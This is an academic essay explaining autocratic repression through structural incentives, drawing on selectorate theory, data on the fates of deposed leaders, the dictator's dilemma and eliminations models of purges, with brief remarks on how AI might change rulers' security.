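# Why autocrats repress: structural incentives for cruelty, and what AI-secured power would change

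## Explaining cruelty by a ruler's position

An autocrat, or dictator, is a ruler whom no free election can remove. The term covers hereditary kings, generals who took power by force, heads of single ruling parties, and presidents who won one fair election and then prevented another. All rely to some degree on repression, meaning coercion by the state against people under its rule, from surveillance and arrest to killing. Some autocrats have jailed a few hundred opponents and died of natural causes, while others, such as Stalin in the Great Terror of 1937–38, have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

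Many explanations of rulers' cruelty attribute it to character, such as paranoia, sadism or fanaticism. Another explanation is that the need to stay in power, and often to stay alive, can lead a ruler to carry out purges and mass killing, whoever holds the office. If cruelty comes mainly from the danger of losing power, removing that danger, for example with AI systems that do the work of soldiers, police and taxpayers, should also remove much of the cruelty, but if it comes mainly from character, the same change would only free the ruler from restraints.

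Instrumental cruelty is harm a ruler inflicts to serve another end, such as survival in office. Gratuitous cruelty is harm for its own sake, with no gain in security or income. A single killing can be both, and outsiders often misread the motive. Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda in the 1970s, has a popular reputation as a madman, but *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) describes a more calculating man. In 1978, with the economy collapsing and the army restless, Amin began to purge his inner circle. His second-in-command had a highly suspicious car accident, army units loyal to him revolted, and Amin sent troops after the survivors when they fled into Tanzania. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers where no Tanzanian force had fought. Their commanders concluded that these were executed mutineers, dumped there to pass for battle casualties. The killings were instrumental,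 whatever Amin felt about them.

### The argument in four steps

The structural argument concerns incentives that come from a ruler's position and would face anyone who held it and wished to keep it. It runs as follows:

1. Rulers want to keep power.
2. Losing power is often dangerous for them.
3. In some positions, harming people raises the chance of keeping power.
4. So a ruler in such a position who had no taste for cruelty would still inflict it.

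Political scientists have largely taken the first step for granted since Anthony Downs's work of 1957, and it needs little defence, since people indifferent to power seldom win it in an autocracy. Theories diverge at the third step. Selectorate theory, for example, starts from the small number of supporters a ruler has to satisfy, while other theories start from what the ruler cannot find out or from the army's ability to turn against the ruler.

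The fourth step does not quite follow from the other three. "No taste for cruelty" could describe a ruler who is indifferent to other people's suffering or one who hates it. The indifferent ruler will harm people whenever harm works better than alternatives such as bribes and concessions. The ruler who hates suffering will harm people only if the fear of losing power outweighs the revulsion. The second step therefore matters more than it first appears, because the worse the fate that awaits a fallen ruler, the stronger the revulsion that fear can overcome.

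The structural argument would be weaker if rulers who faced the same threats with the same means behaved very differently, or if rulers destroyed people who posed no danger and gained no security by it. Those gains should be judged by what the ruler could have expected at the time. Amin's war with Tanzania was a bad gamble, since Tanzanian troops drove him from power in 1979, but it was still an attempt to protect his rule. Defenders of the argument can easily abuse this allowance by calling any pointless massacre a miscalculation, and they can nearly always find some difference between two rulers' positions. Cases therefore support the argument only where its defenders specify beforehand which positions will produce violence.

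Cruelty can also endanger a ruler, which is consistent with the third step. In its review of earlier research, *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, lists excessive violence against potential enemies among dictators' choices that make a coup more likely.

### What happens to rulers who lose power

The best evidence for the second step comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It records how each leader left office and the worst thing that happened to them within a year of leaving. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza distinguish regular exits, which follow the country's own rules and conventions (an election defeat, a term limit, a retirement), from irregular ones, which break them and usually involve force.

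| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Unpunished | Exile | Prison | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular exit, at domestic hands | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removal by a foreign state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Goemans's own study of 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003 found almost the same rates. About 8% of leaders who left office in a regular way were punished, compared with 80% of those who left in an irregular way. The two samples overlap heavily, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

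Exile is the loosest category of punishment in these figures, since it includes rulers who retire comfortably abroad. If only prison and death count, the share punished falls to 38% after an irregular exit, against 2% after a regular one, still a ratio of almost twenty to one. The data also mix democratic leaders with autocrats. *Dealing with Dictators* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2014) summarises research which finds that autocrats are more likely than democrats to be punished after office. The risk is highest for military rulers and for personalist ones, who control policy and appointments themselves, unchecked by a party or an army council. And the correlation does not prove that the manner of exit causes the punishment, because a brutal ruler gives people reasons both to remove him by force and to take revenge afterwards. If this partly explains the correlation, past cruelty gives a ruler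 a motive for more, since each crime makes stepping down more dangerous.

Coup leaders can have a practical reason, besides revenge, to punish the ruler they overthrew. Goemans points out that they need to stop their predecessor from rallying supporters and coming back, and exile, prison and execution all achieve that. Haiti is an extreme case. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza trace the fates of its presidents from December 1908 to July 1915: four went into exile, one died in an explosion, one went to prison, one faced execution, and a mob dragged the last out of the French legation and tore him to pieces. They ask why anyone would want such a job, and suggest one possible answer is that a serious contender who stays out of office is also in danger from whoever holds it.

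A frightened ruler could in principle give up power in exchange for a guarantee of safety, but Albertus and Menaldo explain that the guarantee is worth little once the ruler has lost the means to enforce it. Opposition leaders have strong reason to promise immunity beforehand and break the promise later, and a new democracy may bring in politicians who never agreed to the bargain. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya ignored repeated appeals to take asylum in 2011 and was killed by his own people that year. Albertus and Menaldo argue that his refusal was not irrational. They also find, however, that dictators who leave behind a constitution of their own making are much less likely to be severely punished. General Pinochet's constitution in Chile, which was still in force when democracy returned in 1990, gave members of the old elite seats in the senate for life and let the armed forces choose their own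 head.

The danger therefore depends a good deal on who takes over. In the 56 transitions to democracy that Goemans and his co-authors count after 1974, only 16 of the outgoing rulers went into exile or prison. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, report preliminary evidence that punishment is likelier when the whole regime falls with the ruler, or when a new autocracy replaces it, than when the regime survives or democracy follows. (A regime, in their usage, is the set of rules that decides which group supplies the leaders and who can constrain them.)

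An autocrat who can stay in power until death has good reason to do so. Unlike other ways of leaving power, dying in office leaves the ruler nothing to fear afterwards, and it is usually safe for the ruler's associates too. In *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87% of cases.

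There is some evidence that rulers act on these fears. In earlier work, Goemans found that German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War, though they knew they were losing, because of the fate they expected after office. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, by Debs and Goemans, proposes and tests a formal model in which leaders concede more readily to foreign opponents when losing office would harm them less. It is reasonable to infer that the same fear drives repression at home, but both studies concern war and do not establish this.

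### Insiders, the population and foreign states

An autocrat can lose power to members of the regime, the population, or other states. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined how autocrats lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish the manner of exit for 303 of them. Insiders removed 205, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so the 205 include Nikita Khrushchev, whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

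Geddes, Wright and Frantz's data also support this. Only about 45% of leadership changes in post-war autocracies brought down the regime.

Coups have since become a less common way for autocrats to lose office, and revolts a more common one. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. Military coups removed almost half of all autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10% in the last decade of the data. The share who fell amid revolt rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War and reached a quarter in 2010–2012, the years of the Arab Spring. These percentages are not comparable with Svolik's, because their totals also include rulers who left through elections, term limits or death.

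These counts include only the threats that succeeded, which may differ from the ones rulers fear. An autocrat who crushes every protest and then falls to a general is counted as a victim of insiders, although fear of the population may have driven most of what he did. Successful uprisings would be rare if uprisings posed little danger to rulers, but also if repression worked.

One threat to a ruler can also increase another. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protest endangers a ruler directly, because citizens stop complying, and indirectly, because it encourages members of the elite to defect. Romania in December 1989 fits this pattern. Nicolae Ceaușescu faced a hostile crowd in Bucharest and ordered the security forces to disperse it, but as protests spread, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was then executed after a summary military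 trial. In Gambia, the pressure came from voters and from abroad. Yahya Jammeh lost an election in December 2016 and refused to leave. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch 2017) describes how neighbouring West African states threatened to send in troops, and how he then agreed, after last-minute diplomacy, to fly into exile in Equatorial Guinea.

### Is the position enough?

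The claim that autocrats kill "regardless of personality" can mean that anyone in an autocrat's position would kill. It can also mean, more weakly, that the position makes killing more likely, perhaps much more likely, but that the ruler's character can still raise or lower the probability.

The strong claim is false if "the position" means only being an autocrat. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 purges of army and security officers under 566 autocratic leaders between 1965 and 2005. Most of these leaders never carried out a violent purge, in which officers were arrested, jailed or killed, though a few did so often. News reports will have missed some cases, but hardly enough to reverse the pattern.

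A defender can answer that these 566 people did not share one position. Shih, Zhang and Liu start from the same puzzle: Franco in Spain and Salazar in Portugal ruled calmly, while Stalin and Mao dismissed or executed officials who had served them loyally for years. In their model, a dictator needs a skilled lieutenant to defeat dangers he cannot handle alone, but every success makes the lieutenant more powerful, until one of the two may have reason to strike first. Neither has any taste for cruelty. Changing only how often outside dangers arise can produce stable rule, purges, coups or civil war. The model shows that rulers can behave differently without differing in character, but it does not establish that outside dangers explain the difference between Franco and Stalin.

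There are good arguments for explaining cruelty by a ruler's personality. Ronald Wintrobe, in a 1998 book that Svolik discusses, attributed differences in repression to the preferences of individual dictators. An autocrat faces fewer checks than an elected leader, so a private wish for revenge or domination more easily becomes policy. Someone who betrayed and killed rivals to gain power is unlikely to resemble the average citizen, so a brutal record in office may show only what kind of person gets the job. Personality also affects how rulers perceive danger. Two rulers can read the same report of a plot and judge it differently, and the more suspicious one will kill more people.

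Bashar al-Assad of Syria is hard to explain by the filter alone. He trained as an eye doctor, was living in London, and entered politics only because his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car accident in 1994. As the Arab Spring approached in 2011, his government froze electricity prices and raised public salaries. Within weeks of the first mass protests, it was firing live rounds at demonstrators. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who faced protests in the same season, fled after a few weeks. Part of that difference came from the two men's circumstances. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that Syria's security services were largely clan-based and quickly defended the regime, while some scholars think Tunisia's army resisted calls for a brutal crackdown because it was professional. Ben Ali may therefore have lacked the means Assad had to suppress the protests by force.

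## Why a ruler with few supporters gains from oppressing the rest

The fates of Assad and Ben Ali each depended on the loyalty of a fairly small number of people. Assad's security services stood by him, while Ben Ali's army may not have. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out selectorate theory, which explains how rulers buy that loyalty and how this affects everyone else. The theory does not rely on the ruler's character, which the book illustrates with Leopold II, a mild king in Belgium and a murderous one in the Congo. It assumes only that rulers want to hold office, since they need it to pursue any other political aim.

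### The people a ruler has to pay

The theory describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone with a formal or practical chance of becoming one of the ruler's necessary supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters a ruler must keep to stay in power. Under a directly elected president, S is roughly the adult population and W is half of it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, put W at a quarter of S in a British-style parliament, because a prime minister needs half the voters in half the districts. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) apply the same terms to other regimes. In a one-party state, the party's members are the selectorate and its central committee is the coalition. In a junta, the selectorate is the officer corps and the coalition is a critical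 group of generals and colonels.

Rulers hold a coalition together with public goods, such as national defence and the rule of law, which reach everyone, and private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which reach only coalition members. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a simple example of how the mix depends on the size of the coalition, W. A ruler has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The switch comes at fifty supporters, however generous she is.

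Most real policies combine the two. The same paper cites Robert Bates's work on African agriculture. Government boards bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and kept farmers producing with subsidised loans, fertiliser and seed. The subsidies let governments choose which farmers to help, whereas a better price would have helped them all.

### Why supporters stay loyal

Money alone does not explain why supporters stay loyal, since a rival could offer them the same amount. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model the contest as an endlessly repeated game. In each round, the ruler picks a coalition, decides how much to spend on public and private goods, and keeps what is left. A challenger then makes his own offer, and everyone in the selectorate chooses between them. The ruler falls only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of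 the challenger's coalition back him.

The challenger is at a disadvantage because nobody can hold him to a promise about later rounds. Once in power, he can drop the people who put him there and bring in others he likes better. The model assumes that everyone knows whom the current ruler likes (her "affinities"), while the challenger's affinities stay hidden until he takes office. A defector therefore has the same chance of a lasting place as any other selector, W/S, and faces exclusion with probability 1 − W/S. (The 2002 paper prints W/S as the risk of exclusion, but its reasoning requires 1 − W/S.) Supporters who stay with the current ruler do not face this risk, because she has already chosen them.

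Suppose the ruler divides 1,000 equally among supporters in every round, and the selectorate numbers 10,000. With ten supporters, each gets 100, and a defector has a 0.1% chance of a place in the next ruler's lasting coalition. With 5,000 supporters, each gets 0.2, and a defector's chance is 50%. Members of the small coalition therefore have much more to lose by defecting, since they would give up a large income and almost certainly be excluded.

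This also determines how little the ruler can get away with paying. Leave out public goods for simplicity, and suppose people value a payment in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payment now. An income of g per round is then worth 10g in all, of which 9g lies in the future. A defector can get at most 1,000/W at once, because the challenger cannot offer more than the whole pot, and after that has a W/S chance of g in each round. Supporters stay loyal if

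10g ≥ 1,000/W + 9g × (W/S).

The smallest g that satisfies this gives the following results for three imaginary countries.

| System | W | S | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Payment per supporter | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 10 | 20 | 50% | 18.2 | 818 |
| Rigged-election autocracy | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 900 |
| Democracy | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% | 0.04 | 818 |

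The democracy is the least realistic of the three, since a leader with 5,000 supporters would spend the money on public goods. The two autocracies show why rulers prefer a small W and a large S. Both rulers need ten supporters, but the one who can find replacements among 10,000 people pays each supporter little more than half as much, so coalition members would rather belong to the junta. On this account, sham elections in which everyone can vote are useful to a dictator because his supporters see how many people could replace them.

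The model gives a fallen ruler a payoff of zero, which leaves out the exile, prison or death that often follows an irregular exit. A ruler who expected any of these would go further to avoid losing power.

### From loyalty to oppression

In the 2002 model, the ruler's only instruments are public and private goods, and a ruler who provides enough of them survives without hurting anyone. The 2003 book adds oppression. A passage from it, which a reader copied out on Douban, a Chinese review site, starts with the members of the selectorate who are outside the coalition. In the model, these people always back a challenger, because they have no private goods to lose and a change of ruler offers them some hope of receiving them. The ruler can discourage them by making it dangerous to back a challenger, and has the most incentive to do so when they stand to gain the most.

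Supporters gain only private goods from being in the coalition, since they would receive the public goods outside it too. Each member receives private goods worth 18.2 in the junta, 10 in the rigged-election autocracy and 0.04 in the democracy. This gain is large when the coalition (W) is small, because few people share the private goods. It is larger still when the selectorate (S) is also small, because the ruler can't threaten her supporters with replacement as easily and has to give them more.

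A small selectorate also improves an outsider's odds of a lasting place in the ruling coalition. Anyone the challenger recruits may collect up to 100 immediately in either autocracy, but the chance of a lasting place adds about 82 for an officer outside the junta's coalition and only about 0.09 for a voter in the rigged-election system. The theory therefore predicts that generals and monarchs will oppress their selectorates more often than democratic leaders or autocrats who rig elections. The size of the prize matters as well as the odds. Outsiders in the democracy have the same 50% chance as those in the junta, but their prize is only 0.04, so the ruler has no need to frighten them away from seeking it.

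Oppression can also save the ruler money. People who expect prison for backing a challenger will want a larger bribe to take the risk, so the ruler can pay the coalition less to stay loyal. Even a ruler who had no taste for cruelty and only wanted to keep more money would have a reason to make arrests, provided the police cost less than the savings.

The ruler must also find people willing to carry out the oppression. Coalition members will readily suppress outsiders, whose success would cost them their income. According to the book, this is why the army and secret police are so important to the coalition in autocracies. Members are less willing to destroy a challenger from their own ranks, because the ruler pays them well only while they could defect to a credible rival. If every possible rival were dead, the payments could stop. The book suggests that rulers can instead give this job to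 selectors outside the coalition, who may earn a place in it by doing so.

### Challengers, the disenfranchised and one-party terror

Some of the worst mass killings of the twentieth century took place in one-party states, including the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. Both had a tiny leadership and a mass party, and Soviet citizens voted in single-candidate elections. These states resemble the rigged-election autocracy, where the theory predicts less oppression of the selectorate than in a junta.

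That prediction covers only one group of victims, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The book treats challengers separately. A challenger stands to win the ruler's own position, which is worth more when S is large. In the example, the ruler keeps 90 times a supporter's income in the rigged-election autocracy and 45 times in the junta. The book therefore predicts that rulers will oppress challengers most where W is small and S is large. It predicts the harshest treatment for challengers from inside the coalition, because the ruler loses a supporter when one of them stands against her.

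People outside the selectorate, the disenfranchised, get no private goods and have no chance of any. Where W is small, they also get few public goods, and their only remedies are to leave the country or overthrow the system. A ruler with a small coalition therefore has reason to oppress them whatever the size of S. A larger selectorate leaves fewer people disenfranchised, but ordinary selectors then live almost as badly as the disenfranchised and may join a revolution instead of resisting it. Selectorate theory predicts that domestic resistance will be most intense in these regimes and that their rulers will concentrate on preventing people from organising.

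The theory is therefore compatible with mass terror in a one-party state but does not predict it. Juntas should be harsher to ordinary selectors and one-party states harsher to challengers, and the theory has no common scale for adding up the two. The incentive to oppress each person is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In the example, the junta has only ten selectors outside its coalition to frighten, while the rigged-election autocracy has 9,990. The argument explains why a ruler would punish people who back a challenger or might be about to, but it gives no clear reason to kill people who would never have backed one.

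It is also hard to decide how large S was in such a state. In the Soviet Union it could mean every adult who voted, every party member, or only officials with a realistic chance of reaching the central committee. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) use the theory to study why communist rule survived in countries such as China, Vietnam and Cuba, but in later work they questioned whether an authoritarian regime's rules determine its selectorate and winning coalition. If the rules do not, a defender of the theory can choose whichever S fits the number of people killed.

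Rulers can also respond to the disenfranchised without violence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the threat of revolution to the theory and find that a ruler can meet it either by providing more public goods, which gives people less reason to revolt, or by cutting the ones that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Cutting these goods damages the economy, because people also need information and contact with each other to trade and work. It therefore suits rulers who have a small coalition to compensate and do not depend on taxing their subjects' work. Other rulers may do better by making concessions and even enlarging the coalition. In a later talk, Bueno de Mesquita called Jerry Rawlings of Ghana the classic example. Dependence on taxes thus works against the incentive to oppress that a small coalition creates.

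### What human rights records show

*Thinking Inside the Box* (Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues, 2005) examined which features of a political system go with less abuse. It measured abuse from 1976 to 2001 on the Political Terror Scale, which researchers compile from Amnesty International and US State Department reports. The scale runs from 1, where political murder is extremely rare and nobody goes to prison for their views, to 5, where terror extends to the whole population. To measure political institutions, the paper used five components of Polity IV, a dataset that rates how democratic countries are, rather than a direct measure of W. Of the five, the competitiveness of political participation mattered most.

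| Competitiveness of participation | Observations (one country in one year) | Average abuse score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3.15 |
| Repressed | 952 | 2.98 |
| Suppressed | 477 | 3.00 |
| Factional | 473 | 3.11 |
| Transitional | 404 | 2.76 |
| Full multiparty competition | 454 | 1.58 |

Abuse barely changes over the first four steps, falls a little at the fifth and drops sharply at the last. More than 93% of the observations with full multiparty competition are in the two best categories of the terror scale. Legal and political limits on the executive are not enough without such competition. Where those limits were strongest, the average score was 2.77 with incomplete multiparty competition and 1.51 with full competition.

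The paper also uses regressions to relate institutions to abuse five years later, controlling for war, population and the earlier level of abuse. A country's overall democracy score did not predict abuse, but whether it reached the top step on the separate components did. Countries that held competitive elections for the executive but restricted parties, or left the winner largely unchecked, tended to have worse records. Most of these countries were in Latin America, but they also included Thailand and Ghana.

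The results fit the broad claim that rulers who answer to many people abuse fewer of them, but they fit the arithmetic of private goods less well. If W grew steadily along the scale, outsiders' potential gain would shrink fastest at the bottom. Going from 10 supporters to 100 cuts each share of the pot from 100 to 10, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts it only from 1 to 0.2. Abuse should then decline early along the scale, but in the data it declines late. The scale may not track W, though, because an autocrat who allows factions to compete may still depend on the same ten generals.

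Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer another explanation for the sudden drop, which is that leaders gain little by crushing a rival who may soon have the power to crush them. This fear of retaliation could restrain a leader even if no private goods were at stake. Part of the drop may also come from how Polity IV scores countries. The lower steps have labels such as "repressed" and "suppressed", and a government that jails its opponents can hardly receive the top score for competition.

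The study also examined Helen Fein's hypothesis of "more murder in the middle", which holds that violence is worst in half-democratic countries, where challengers have room to organise and the elite still has the means to stop them. The overall democracy score fitted that pattern, with improvement starting at about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its components gave mixed results. The study's preferred interpretation was a threshold near full democracy. None of these tests compares juntas with rigged-election autocracies, so they don't test the book's most distinctive prediction about oppression.

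### The dispute over measuring W

The statistical tests in the 2003 book measure W and S directly but crudely, with five possible values for W and three for S. The book reports that W predicted a wide range of outcomes better than democracy did. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) identifies an error in the method. W and democracy are closely correlated, at about 0.8, so isolating the effect of W requires comparing countries that are equally democratic. The book instead replaced each country's democracy score with the part of it that W and S could not explain. This credits W with everything that W and democracy have in common, and Clarke and Stone prove that the bias is the same as if democracy had been left out of the analysis.

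With the correction, the coefficient on W in the test on government spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47, so larger coalitions went with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Of the 70 coefficients that Clarke and Stone re-estimated, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

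None of these tests concerned killing or torture. The closest were those on civil liberties and political rights, which the book counts as public goods. W's estimated effect on civil liberties shrank by at least 95%. Its estimated effect on political rights shrank by at least half but remained significant.

Clarke and Stone allow that the theory may be right and the data at fault. They tried a better measure of W/S, from work by Bingham Powell, and got 10 significant results against the theory, 2 in favour and 17 that were not significant. A defender could also argue that if democracies behave better because their coalitions are large, holding democracy constant removes the effect that the theory describes. This objection has some merit, but the book's measure of W came largely from Polity scores, which makes it hard to show that W, rather than some other feature of democracy, explains the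 better behaviour.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of their method but rejecting the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than W, the size of the coalition, and maintained that W does predict public and private goods. The exchange was mainly about those goods, and oppression was at most a side issue.

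Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later made a new estimate of W and used it to study torture. Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), the transcript of a talk they gave at Harvard, reports regressions that compare each country with itself in other years and allow for worldwide changes over time. As the coalition grew, torture fell and freedom of assembly increased. This is better evidence on oppression than the earlier tests, because lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography, cannot explain the result. A change of ruler or a war still could, if it affected both the size of the coalition and the use of torture.

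The same regressions show that torture rises with a ruler's time in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also find that long-serving rulers face fewer coups and revolutions, so the rulers who torture more appear to be the safer ones. This fits poorly with the view that insecurity is the main cause of cruelty. Torture may have made these rulers safe. Bueno de Mesquita suggested in the talk that any such selection should work the other way, because leaders who do better last longer, but that is hard to reconcile with his own conclusion that good policy shortens the careers of rulers with small coalitions. Another possible explanation is that rulers who no longer fear their supporters have fewer reasons to restrain themselves.

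## Why a ruler who cannot identify enemies kills innocent people

Selectorate theory gives a ruler no clear reason to kill people who would never back a challenger. But he can have a reason if he cannot tell them apart from people who would. Repression makes telling them apart harder, because people who fear the police hide their opinions.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they think. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book, Wintrobe points out that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether his subjects really worship him. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Nero could have put his audience to death, so they would have applauded however he played.

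Wintrobe concluded that the more power a dictator has, the more reason he has to be afraid. Ceaușescu's fall seems to support this. In December 1989, a crowd assembled by his own officials jeered him. He had reason to expect cheers, because a crowd in the same square had cheered him in 1968 when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

But repression also helps a ruler stop unrest early. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In the 2024 version, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see how much support people express in public. People always express support for a popular ruler, but they may also pretend to support an unpopular one, and they are more likely to pretend in a more repressive regime. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. Mobilising defeats any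 challenge but is costly, though less so in a repressive regime, where the forces are already on the payroll. Finally, the opposition decides whether to challenge him. He loses power only if he is unpopular, faces a challenge and has not mobilised.

If people openly express discontent, the ruler knows he is unpopular and mobilises. The dilemma arises when they praise him. Suppose the ruler and the opposition both initially give him a 40% chance of being popular, and the opposition will challenge him if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular.

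- In a mildly repressive regime, an unpopular ruler might hear false praise 20% of the time. Praise then raises the chance that he is popular to 77%, the opposition stays at home, and he is safe without mobilising.
- In a more repressive regime, he might hear false praise half the time. Praise now raises the chance only to 57%, so the opposition will challenge him unless he mobilises. If mobilising costs half of what power is worth to him, he will prefer to gamble on being popular, and 43% of the time he will lose.
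- In a very repressive regime, he might hear false praise 90% of the time. Praise tells him almost nothing, but mobilising is cheap, so he always does it.

Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds for the middle case but not for the last one, where the ruler keeps power whether or not people like him. The population suffers for that security. In the example, 43% of the crackdowns that follow public praise happen when the ruler is popular and faces no threat.

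A semi-competitive election, which the ruler can rig but could still lose, makes the dilemma less severe. In the middle case, the ruler does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular and wins 57% of the time if he is not. Victory is then just credible enough to deter the opposition, and his chance of survival rises from 57% to 82%. But Gehlbach and colleagues find that if a repressive apparatus is neither very easy nor very hard to build, a ruler who can hold such elections may choose more repression than one who can't, because the elections make up for some of the lost credibility of public praise. The earlier *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2022) also found that a government has reason to limit its censorship so that it stays informed.

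### How many people a badly informed ruler removes

Gehlbach and colleagues' model can explain unnecessary crackdowns but not the number or identity of their victims, because the ruler only chooses whether to mobilise. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) addresses both with an "eliminations model". Gregory and colleagues developed it to explain Stalin's terror against ordinary citizens, but its logic applies more generally. A brutal dictator can adjust the population to suit his policies, instead of adjusting his policies to suit voters as a democratic politician does.

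The model has three main quantities. The share of enemies in the population is α. The revolution threshold, θ, is the share of enemies above which a revolt would succeed, so a secure ruler has a high θ. The accuracy of the police, ρ, is the probability that they label a person correctly, whether or not that person is an enemy. By assumption, ρ is above one half and enemies are a minority.

Police who make mistakes will label some loyal people as enemies. The share of real enemies among the people they label is

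q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

If the ruler removes a share m of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, he removes qm real enemies. The share of enemies among the survivors is then (α − qm)/(1 − m). He is safe once this falls to θ, which gives the number of people he has to remove:

m* = (α − θ)/(q − θ), or zero if α is at most θ.

Suppose a country of 1,000 people has 100 enemies of the ruler (α = 0.10), and a revolt succeeds if enemies exceed 5% of the population (θ = 0.05). If the police are right 90% of the time, they correctly label 90 of the 100 enemies but also mislabel 90 of the 900 loyal people. Half of the 180 people on their list are innocent. To be safe, the ruler must kill about 111 of the people on the list, or 11% of the population. This leaves about 889 people, of whom 44 are enemies.

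The table gives the results for three levels of accuracy. All figures except those in the last column are shares of the whole population.

| Accuracy (ρ) | Labelled as enemies | Removed (m*) | Real enemies removed | Innocent people removed | Innocent share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34% | 32% | 6.6% | 25.5% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 11% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 8% |

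When the police are inaccurate, the ruler removes more people but about the same number of real enemies, so almost all the extra victims are innocent. He gains nothing from removing them. It even harms him slightly, because with fewer loyal people left, the remaining enemies make up a larger share of the population. He removes them only because they are on the same list as the enemies. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) conclude in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly remove innocent people.

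With perfect information, the ruler would remove 5.3% of the population, all of them enemies. (The 2007 paper gives α − θ, or 5%, for this case, which ignores that removals shrink the population.) If the threshold were 0.10 instead of 0.05, he would not need to remove anyone, however bad his police were.

The formula also stops working below a certain accuracy, because the ruler cannot remove more people than the police have labelled. In the example, that limit is about 0.68. At 0.6, he would have to remove 54% of the population, but only 42% are on the list. Even if he removed all of them, more than 5% of the survivors would be enemies. Mass repression would not make him safe, so on the model's assumptions he would have no reason to start it.

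Elimination in the model can mean execution, prison or exile, so m* is not a forecast of deaths. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, notes that Fidel Castro in Cuba and Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe pushed thousands of "undesirables" to emigrate, and that Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and Islom Karimov of Uzbekistan relied on open borders to get rid of dissenters. Emigration also partly solves the information problem, because the people most eager to leave often dislike the regime. The model does not explain why a ruler would kill people he could expel or imprison. One possible reason is that exiles and prisoners may come back.

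Removing opponents can also make a ruler's propaganda more effective. In Gitmez and Sonin's (2023) model, when repression eliminates the more sceptical citizens, the regime can influence the rest more heavily.

### Better information makes repression cheaper

The ruler in the eliminations model first decides whether to repress at all, and then how many people to remove. If he doesn't repress, he democratises, which means standing in an election against a challenger. Each removal has drawbacks for him, such as the effort of carrying it out or the loss of a worker. He represses if staying in power without an election, after accounting for these drawbacks, is worth more to him than his prospects in the election.

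More accurate police reduce the number of people a ruler has to remove, which makes repression more attractive to him. A ruler who has already chosen repression will therefore have fewer victims, but one who would otherwise have democratised may now choose repression. Suppose a ruler would rather hold an election than remove more than 10% of the population. With an accuracy of 0.7 or 0.9, he holds the election and there are no victims. With an accuracy of 0.99, he represses and removes about 58,000 people in every million. The effect is the same whether the better information comes from informers or from AI.

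The model does not determine which effect is larger overall. That depends on how many rulers are close to switching, and perhaps few autocrats seriously consider a fair election. Like the selectorate model, it also leaves out the prison or death that may follow losing an election, a risk that would make rulers more willing to repress.

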